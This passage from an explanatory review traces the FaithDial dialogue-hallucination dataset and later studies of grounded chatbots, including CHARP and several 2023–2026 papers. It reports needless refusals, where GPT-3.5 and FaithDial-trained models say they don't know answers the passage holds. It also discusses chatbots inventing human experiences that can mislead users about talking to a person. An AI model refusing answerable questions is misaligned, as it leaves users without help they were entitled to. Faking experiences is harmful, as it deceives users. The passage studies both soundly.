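| FaithDial, CTRL | 20.8% | 2.55 | 1.42 | 2.10 |
| FaithDial, loss truncation | 24.2% | 3.59 | 2.42 | 2.03 |
| FaithDial, InfoNCE | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

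(The 0.92 for CTRL can't be right if 1 was the lowest possible rating, so there is a mistake in either the figure or the description of the scale.)

Changing the data reduced hallucination much more than changing the method. The best method for WoW, loss truncation, cut hallucination by 13.3 points, less than half the reduction from training plain T5 on FaithDial instead. Adding InfoNCE to T5 trained on FaithDial cut hallucination by only another 3.3 points. Dziri and colleagues mark that difference as statistically significant, but it is smaller than one standard error if the two sets of 200 replies are treated as independent. InfoNCE's advantage in abstractiveness, 2.92 against 2.43, is more convincing. The automatic scores also support it, since InfoNCE's replies had the lowest word overlap with the snippet of any T5 model trained on FaithDial.

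Every model trained on FaithDial still hallucinated in roughly a fifth or more of its replies, although only about 5.6% of the replies in the dataset are hallucinated. This fits Reddy's remark in the talk that models are "also to blame". As possible reasons, he listed the audit's four untested conjectures.

He also said that a model's performance "is bound by the data quality", which is too strong if taken literally. Plain T5 trained on WoW hallucinated in 55.8% of its replies, compared with the 71.4% that the FaithDial workers found in WoW itself. The comparison is rough because different people judged different conversations. But T5 seems to have been more faithful than its training data when the data were bad, and less faithful when they were good. Bias from pre-training, one of the audit's conjectures, might explain the hallucination that remains after training on good data.

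### Unanswerable questions and other datasets

Human judges found the largest improvement on questions that can't be answered from the snippet. They judged that T5 trained on FaithDial with InfoNCE responded properly to 83.2% of 200 such questions, compared with 33.3% for T5 trained on WoW with loss truncation. These models differ in training method as well as data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from FaithDial. In an example from Reddy's slides, a seeker who designs video games asks whether the chatbot plays any. The WoW model answers that it has always wanted to be an artist, while the FaithDial model answers that as a bot it doesn't play video games, then paraphrases the snippet on game design.

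Dziri and colleagues also took plain T5 trained on FaithDial and tested it, without further training, on the other two datasets from the audit. They compared it with T5 trained on each dataset's own conversations.

| Tested on | Trained on | Hallucination | Cooperative | Abstractive | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 71.4% | 3.53 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| TopicalChat | FaithDial | 41.0% | 3.07 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
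| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 3.43 | 2.51 | 1.57 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 48.4% | 3.29 | 3.23 | 2.14 |

The drop in hallucination is substantial given that the model was not trained on conversations of these kinds or snippets of this length. But more than 40% of its replies still contained unsupported material, and it was less cooperative than the models trained on the datasets themselves. In one TopicalChat conversation, the other speaker mentions that the University of Iowa's visiting-team locker room is painted pink and wonders why. The FaithDial model's reply is faithful but changes the subject. It says it doesn't know, calls a pink room interesting, and then brings up the highest score in football history.

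### The dispute over opinions

Much of what the workers removed from WoW was the wizards' opinions, feelings and stories from their own lives. One objection is that people share such things because it makes conversation enjoyable, and that a chatbot which refuses to may be dull. In the audit, Dziri and colleagues called sharing them "natural in conversations", but added that it often meant ignoring the snippet.

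Reddy answered the objection in October 2022 in a remote keynote at MICROS (2022), a workshop on conversational systems. He listed the belief that chatbots should mimic a human persona as a common pitfall, and argued that a bot can be engaging "without faking". His example was a new answer to the question about a broken heart. The chatbot explains it is a machine and can't feel pain, says it knows a broken heart is intense emotionally and physically, and asks, "Are you doing OK?" Reddy gave another reason for such answers in his workshop abstract, writing that users will trust a system more if it reveals its limitations.

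Other researchers have raised the risk of deception. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, had people rate about 900 short exchanges from nine sources. In some sources commonly used to train chatbots, the raters thought 20 to 30% of the utterances were not possible for a machine. Utterances such as "that movie made me cry" could make users uncomfortable or lead them to think they are talking to a person. *Mirages* (2023) extends this concern to preferences and opinions, which it argues also blur the line between human and machine.

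There is a strong case against invented experiences and a weaker one against opinions. "I think science fiction is an amazing genre" doesn't mislead anyone about the genre, and someone choosing a film may well want a recommendation. FaithDial allows opinions only when the snippet supports them.

The engagement scores seem to support Reddy's position. Training plain T5 on FaithDial instead of WoW raised its average engagement score from 1.72 to 2.33 on FaithDial's test conversations and from 1.39 to 2.78 on WoW's. The score also rose on CMU-DoG, although Dziri and colleagues write that it fell. On TopicalChat, where partners chat as equals and often trade views, it fell from 2.56 to 2.20.

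However, the judges rated engagement only for replies they had already found faithful. On TopicalChat, that left out 71.4% of the replies from the model trained on TopicalChat's own conversations, including any invented stories and unsupported opinions that users might have enjoyed. The scores support Reddy's claim that a faithful chatbot can be engaging, but they don't show whether users would find it more or less engaging than one that makes things up.

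## Later tests of FaithDial and its use in grounding research, 2023 to 2026

Soon after FaithDial appeared, developers could give an instruction-following model such as ChatGPT a question and some passages and ask it to answer from them, instead of fine-tuning a model on conversations. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), Vaibhav Adlakha, Reddy and colleagues tested how well four such models kept to the passages.

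### Correct answers and faithful answers

Adlakha and colleagues scored an answer's faithfulness to the passage given to the model separately from its correctness, meaning whether it accurately gave users what they asked for. When asked where the band One Direction are from, GPT-3.5 named London and Mullingar. The answer was correct but only partly faithful, because the passage supported only London.

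K-Precision, proposed as a measure of faithfulness that takes little compute, is the share of the words in an answer that also appear in the passage. If the passage is "Ottawa is Canada's capital," the answer "Ottawa" scores 1/1, or 100%. The answer "Canada's capital is Ottawa, population one million" scores 4/7, or 57%, because its last three words aren't in the passage.

An older measure, Knowledge-F1, also depends on how much of the passage the answer covers. It gives the one-word answer 40% and the longer one 73%, even though the longer one includes a population that the passage doesn't support. The problem gets worse with longer passages, since a short, faithful answer covers even less of them.

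Four graduate students then judged 600 answers from the models. Adlakha and colleagues dropped cases where the passage turned out to be irrelevant to the question. Of the remaining 544 answers, 85.3% were fully supported by the passage. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, gave one of the answers that were not fully supported. It was asked when pencil makers replaced lead with graphite and answered "1835", although according to the passage pencils had never contained lead.

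The table shows how well several automatic measures agreed with the students. The figures are Spearman correlations multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none.

| Measure | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 55.0 |
| K-Precision | 49.8 |
| Q², based on question answering and entailment | 28.9 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 23.9 |
| FaithCritic | 11.3 |
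| Knowledge-F1 | −10.3 |

FaithCritic did badly, but it was trained on conversational replies based on short snippets, and this test used answers to factual questions. K-Precision has obvious weaknesses too. "Canada's capital is not Ottawa" scores 80% in the example above. A model that copies the whole passage scores 100%, so the metric rewards the copying that FaithDial's workers had to avoid.

The next table shows the models' results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Correctness is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. All four models are several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest.

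| Model | Correctness | K-Precision | Declined with an irrelevant passage | Declined with the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 54.0 | 94.0 | 92.0% | 24.8% |
| Alpaca | 48.8 | 69.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 98.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama-2 | 59.3 | 69.4 | 97.8% | 57.8% |

Adlakha and colleagues concluded that the models "often hallucinate in their responses", which is a little strong given that people found 85.3% of the answers fully supported. A wordy answer can be faithful and still use many words that the passage lacks, so GPT-3.5's K-Precision of 65.5 doesn't mean that a third of its content was invented.

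A more troubling result came from the part of the test in which the prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if the passage did not contain the answer. GPT-3.5 gave that reply almost every time the passage was irrelevant, but also nearly half the time when it was given the right passage. A few of these latter refusals were justified, since the students had found about 9% of the supposedly right passages irrelevant. In a more realistic test with several retrieved passages, adding the same instruction cut GPT-3.5's correctness from 58.0 to 34.1. FaithDial's test of 200 unanswerable questions could not have detected wrongful refusals, because refusing was the right response to every question.

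### CHARP and the neglected conversation

The main criticism of FaithDial came from Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*. They argued that training on FaithDial teaches a model to paraphrase the snippet and ignore the conversation.

Their first experiment used GODEL, a version of T5 with extra training on dialogue. They fine-tuned it on FaithDial, then tested it while hiding more and more of the conversation. BLEU again measures word overlap with the human reply.

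| What the model could see, besides the snippet | BLEU | Critic's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| The last three turns | 15.3 | 0.4% |
| The last two turns | 15.1 | 0.3% |
| The last turn | 14.3 | 0.3% |
| Nothing | 13.1 | 0.0% |

The critic gave its best score to a chatbot that was not given the message it was replying to. The fall in BLEU shows that the model did use the conversation somewhat, mostly the last two turns, but a model could evidently do well on FaithDial without much of the conversation.

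The rewriting may not have caused this. WoW's wizards had already picked most of the snippets to suit the conversation, and FaithDial kept their choices. Ghaddar and colleagues did not run the same experiment on a model trained on WoW, which would have shown whether FaithDial's editing made the problem worse.

In their second experiment, the model has to choose between a relevant fact and a distracting one. They took 1,080 examples from FaithDial's validation set and rewrote each snippet to contain one fact of each kind. They then wrote two versions of the seeker's last message for each example, which makes 2,160 examples. The easy version contains everything the model needs to tell which fact is relevant, while the hard version also requires something from earlier in the conversation.

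In one example, the seeker has said her sister works for a bakery in France. The snippet gives the number of bakeries in France (34,000) and Germany (about 10,000). In the hard version, the seeker asks about good opportunities for bakers "in a different country", and the easy version adds "other than France". The right reply to both is to suggest Germany. Given the hard version, a model trained on FaithDial recited both countries' figures.

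Human annotators labeled each reply as proper or as one of six kinds of error, some of which the table combines. "Copied" means the reply repeated the whole snippet or only the irrelevant part. "Invented" means it added outside information or made another serious error, such as contradicting itself. The 3-shot models were given three examples from FaithDial in the prompt and were not fine-tuned on it.

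| Model | Proper, easy | Proper, hard | Copied, hard | Invented, hard | Critic's hallucination rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 23% | 10% | 69% | 0% | 1.9% |
| GODEL, fine-tuned | 21% | 13% | 67% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 36% | 27% | 54% | 1% | 3.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, 3-shot | 26% | 13% | 9% | 69% | 54.0% |
| Mixtral, 3-shot | 71% | 64% | 9% | 18% | 16.3% |
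| ChatGPT, 3-shot | 66% | 56% | 7% | 25% | 22.8% |

Across the two versions, the critic measured hallucination rates of 0.5% to 1.9% for Flan-T5 and GODEL, but these models replied properly in only 10% to 23% of cases.

Ghaddar and colleagues concluded that models lose the ability to take account of the conversation once they have been fine-tuned on FaithDial. Their figures for Llama-2-7B, the only model they tested both with and without fine-tuning, don't fit this well. Fine-tuning raised its proper replies from 26% to 36% on the easy version and from 13% to 27% on the hard one. If fine-tuning had damaged its use of earlier turns, the gap between the two versions should have grown, but it shrank from 13 points to 9. Mixtral and ChatGPT did far better than any fine-tuned model, but they are much larger, and Ghaddar and colleagues did not fine-tune them.

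Most of the failures also occurred on the easy version, where no earlier turn was needed. The fine-tuned models failed there in 64% to 79% of cases, usually by copying. They had trouble ignoring a distracting fact even when the current question ruled it out. FaithDial gives a model little practice at this, since its snippets weren't written to contain distractors. Under its rules, workers also had to offer the snippet's content even when it didn't answer the seeker. Fine-tuning almost eliminated invention in Llama-2-7B's responses but replaced it with copying.

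There is better evidence of a problem with earlier turns in a less common error, where the chatbot says it doesn't know something that the snippet contains. For the three fine-tuned models, the rate of this error rose from 3–7% on the easy version to 12–14% on the hard one. For the 3-shot models it never exceeded 3%. A model that has missed the mention of France may well treat a snippet about German bakeries as not answering the question, and training on FaithDial taught it to say it doesn't know in such cases. GPT-3.5's needless refusals are the same fault, but they have a different cause.

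### Why the critic and the human judges disagreed

In the original FaithDial study, the best model's hallucination rate was 1.4% by the critic's measure and 19.9% by human judgment. The two later studies suggest an explanation for the gap, although neither tested it directly.

The critic's training examples of faithful replies came largely from FaithDial's own edited replies. A model trained on FaithDial writes in the same style, so the critic may accept its replies because of their style and miss small unsupported additions. Ghaddar and colleagues found that the critic flagged only 0.4% of the human-written replies in FaithDial's test set. When Dziri and colleagues had people check a sample of the edited replies, the checkers flagged 5.6%.

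The critic also seems to rely too much on shared wording. According to Ghaddar and colleagues' annotators, Mixtral and ChatGPT often restated the snippet accurately in different words, and the critic tended to count this as hallucination. If the critic also passes hallucinated replies because they share words with the snippet, it would favour models trained on FaithDial, whose replies share many. Confirming this would require rereading the replies that the critic passed and the judges rejected.

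The critic is a reasonable tool for comparing very different models, but a poor one for checking a particular reply or for showing that hallucination is close to zero. In the CHARP table, its rates for the six models are fairly close to the human figures for invention, and it correctly separates the models that invent a lot from those that invent very little. But it can still misjudge many individual replies even when its totals are close to the human ones. It flagged 16.0% of CHARP's reference answers, which are correct by design. Some of these answers draw on the conversation, which the critic does not take as input. The correlation of 11.3 in the study by Adlakha and colleagues also concerns individual answers.

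A large language model can do better if it gets enough information. Ghaddar and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the whole conversation, the snippet, the reference answer and two examples of each kind of error. Its labels for the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B's outputs agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.88 to 0.89. This task was easier than the one Adlakha and colleagues gave GPT-4, which had to decide whether the passage supported an answer without a reference answer for comparison.

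### FaithDial in later research

Later researchers have used FaithDial for training, testing, or both. Four cases from 2023 to 2026 also show how much the results depend on who or what does the judging.

In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023), Nico Daheim, Dziri and colleagues trained one copy of a model to hallucinate and used this "anti-expert" to work out which changes to subtract from another copy's weights. Their main results were on WoW and another dialogue dataset, but they also trained and tested models on FaithDial. Ghaddar and colleagues report that the critic flagged 0.3% of plain Flan-T5's responses on FaithDial as hallucinated, and 0.1% with the new method. Because both rates were so close to zero, FaithDial and its critic could no longer show whether a new method was an improvement.

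Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, used FaithDial only as a test. Their method, collaborative decoding, needs no training. At each word, the model makes one prediction with the snippet and one without it, and the method blends the two:

blended score = *α* × (score with the snippet) + (1 − *α*) × (score without it)

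The weight *α* rises when the model is more confident with the snippet than without it, and when the two predictions differ sharply. The prediction without the snippet makes the phrasing natural, while the prediction with it keeps the facts consistent with the snippet. A second step favours words that are close in meaning to the snippet or that increase the model's attention to it.

With Llama-2-7B, the method raised the share of replies that a judge model called HalluJudge considered faithful from 86.9% to 90.8%. FaithCritic's average score rose from 28.5 to 32.4. The two scores measure different things and can't be compared directly, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of how faithful the model was. Five human annotators compared replies to 200 FaithDial examples and also preferred the new method for faithfulness.

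Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, used FaithDial for both training and testing. He merged it with WoW and a set of customer-service dialogues, machine-translated the English examples into Hindi, and trained six models to cite numbered passages. Merging it with WoW presumably put back many of the unsupported replies that FaithDial's workers had removed. He mistakenly credits FaithDial to Rashkin and colleagues.

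Pandya reports that hallucination fell to 0.0% for some models, but this rests on an automatic measure alone. The smallest of them, a version of Flan-T5, scored 0.5% on that measure before any training. After training, it scored 0.0%, but just 0.098 out of 1 on a separate automatic measure of factual consistency. The two scores are hard to reconcile if the first measure captured everything that the passages failed to support. Citations were not a reliable sign of grounding either. When Pandya removed the cited passage from the input, the trained Mistral-7B model still cited it in every case he tested.

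The most recent example, *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (Ali, Zoabi and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about models that describe images. Ali and colleagues compared a model's internal activity for truthful and hallucinated captions, then edited its weights to dampen the patterns most associated with hallucination. They also used FaithDial to test the method on Dream, a text model that refines a whole reply over several steps instead of writing it word by word. The hallucination rate measured by FaithCritic fell from 85.9% to 75.4% in their results table (their text gives 92% to 74%). With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the rate fell from 93% to 50%.

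Unlike FaithDial's standard, the instructions to Claude allow a claim if either the snippet or the earlier conversation supports it. This fixes one of the problems that CHARP exposed, since a chatbot can now mention the sister in France without penalty. But it also lets a chatbot repeat a seeker's mistake or build on something it made up in an earlier turn. The instructions are stricter than FaithDial's standard in counting broken or repetitive text as hallucination, so some of the 43-point improvement could come from better-formed sentences rather than greater faithfulness.

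### Hallucination without WoW

The later experiments also provide some evidence on two of the 2022 audit's untested conjectures, pre-training and sampling.

In Ghaddar and colleagues' study, the 3-shot version of Llama-2-7B was not fine-tuned on WoW and was told not to use information from outside the snippet. It still added outside information in 37% of its replies on the hard version and made other serious errors in 32%. Bad examples from WoW can't easily explain these errors. They fit the conjecture that models keep tendencies from their earlier training, though that training included instruction-following as well as raw internet text. Fine-tuning on FaithDial nearly eliminated both kinds of error.

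Yang and colleagues tested the effect of sampling, a comparison missing from the audit. They ran the same models on FaithDial in two ways, once always taking the most probable word and once drawing at random from the few most probable words. The table shows the percentage of replies that HalluJudge classified as faithful.

| Model | Most probable word | Random draw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
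| Llama-2-7B | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 87.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 91.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 90.5 | 85.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.2 | 88.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.9 | 91.6 | 0.3 |

Random sampling made all six models less faithful, which supports the conjecture, but the size of the effect varied widely. Across the three models in the Qwen family, the effect shrank steadily as model size increased. All six models are older and much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over. But even the largest Qwen model gave unfaithful replies about 8% of the time when it always chose the most probable word, and random sampling can't have caused those replies.
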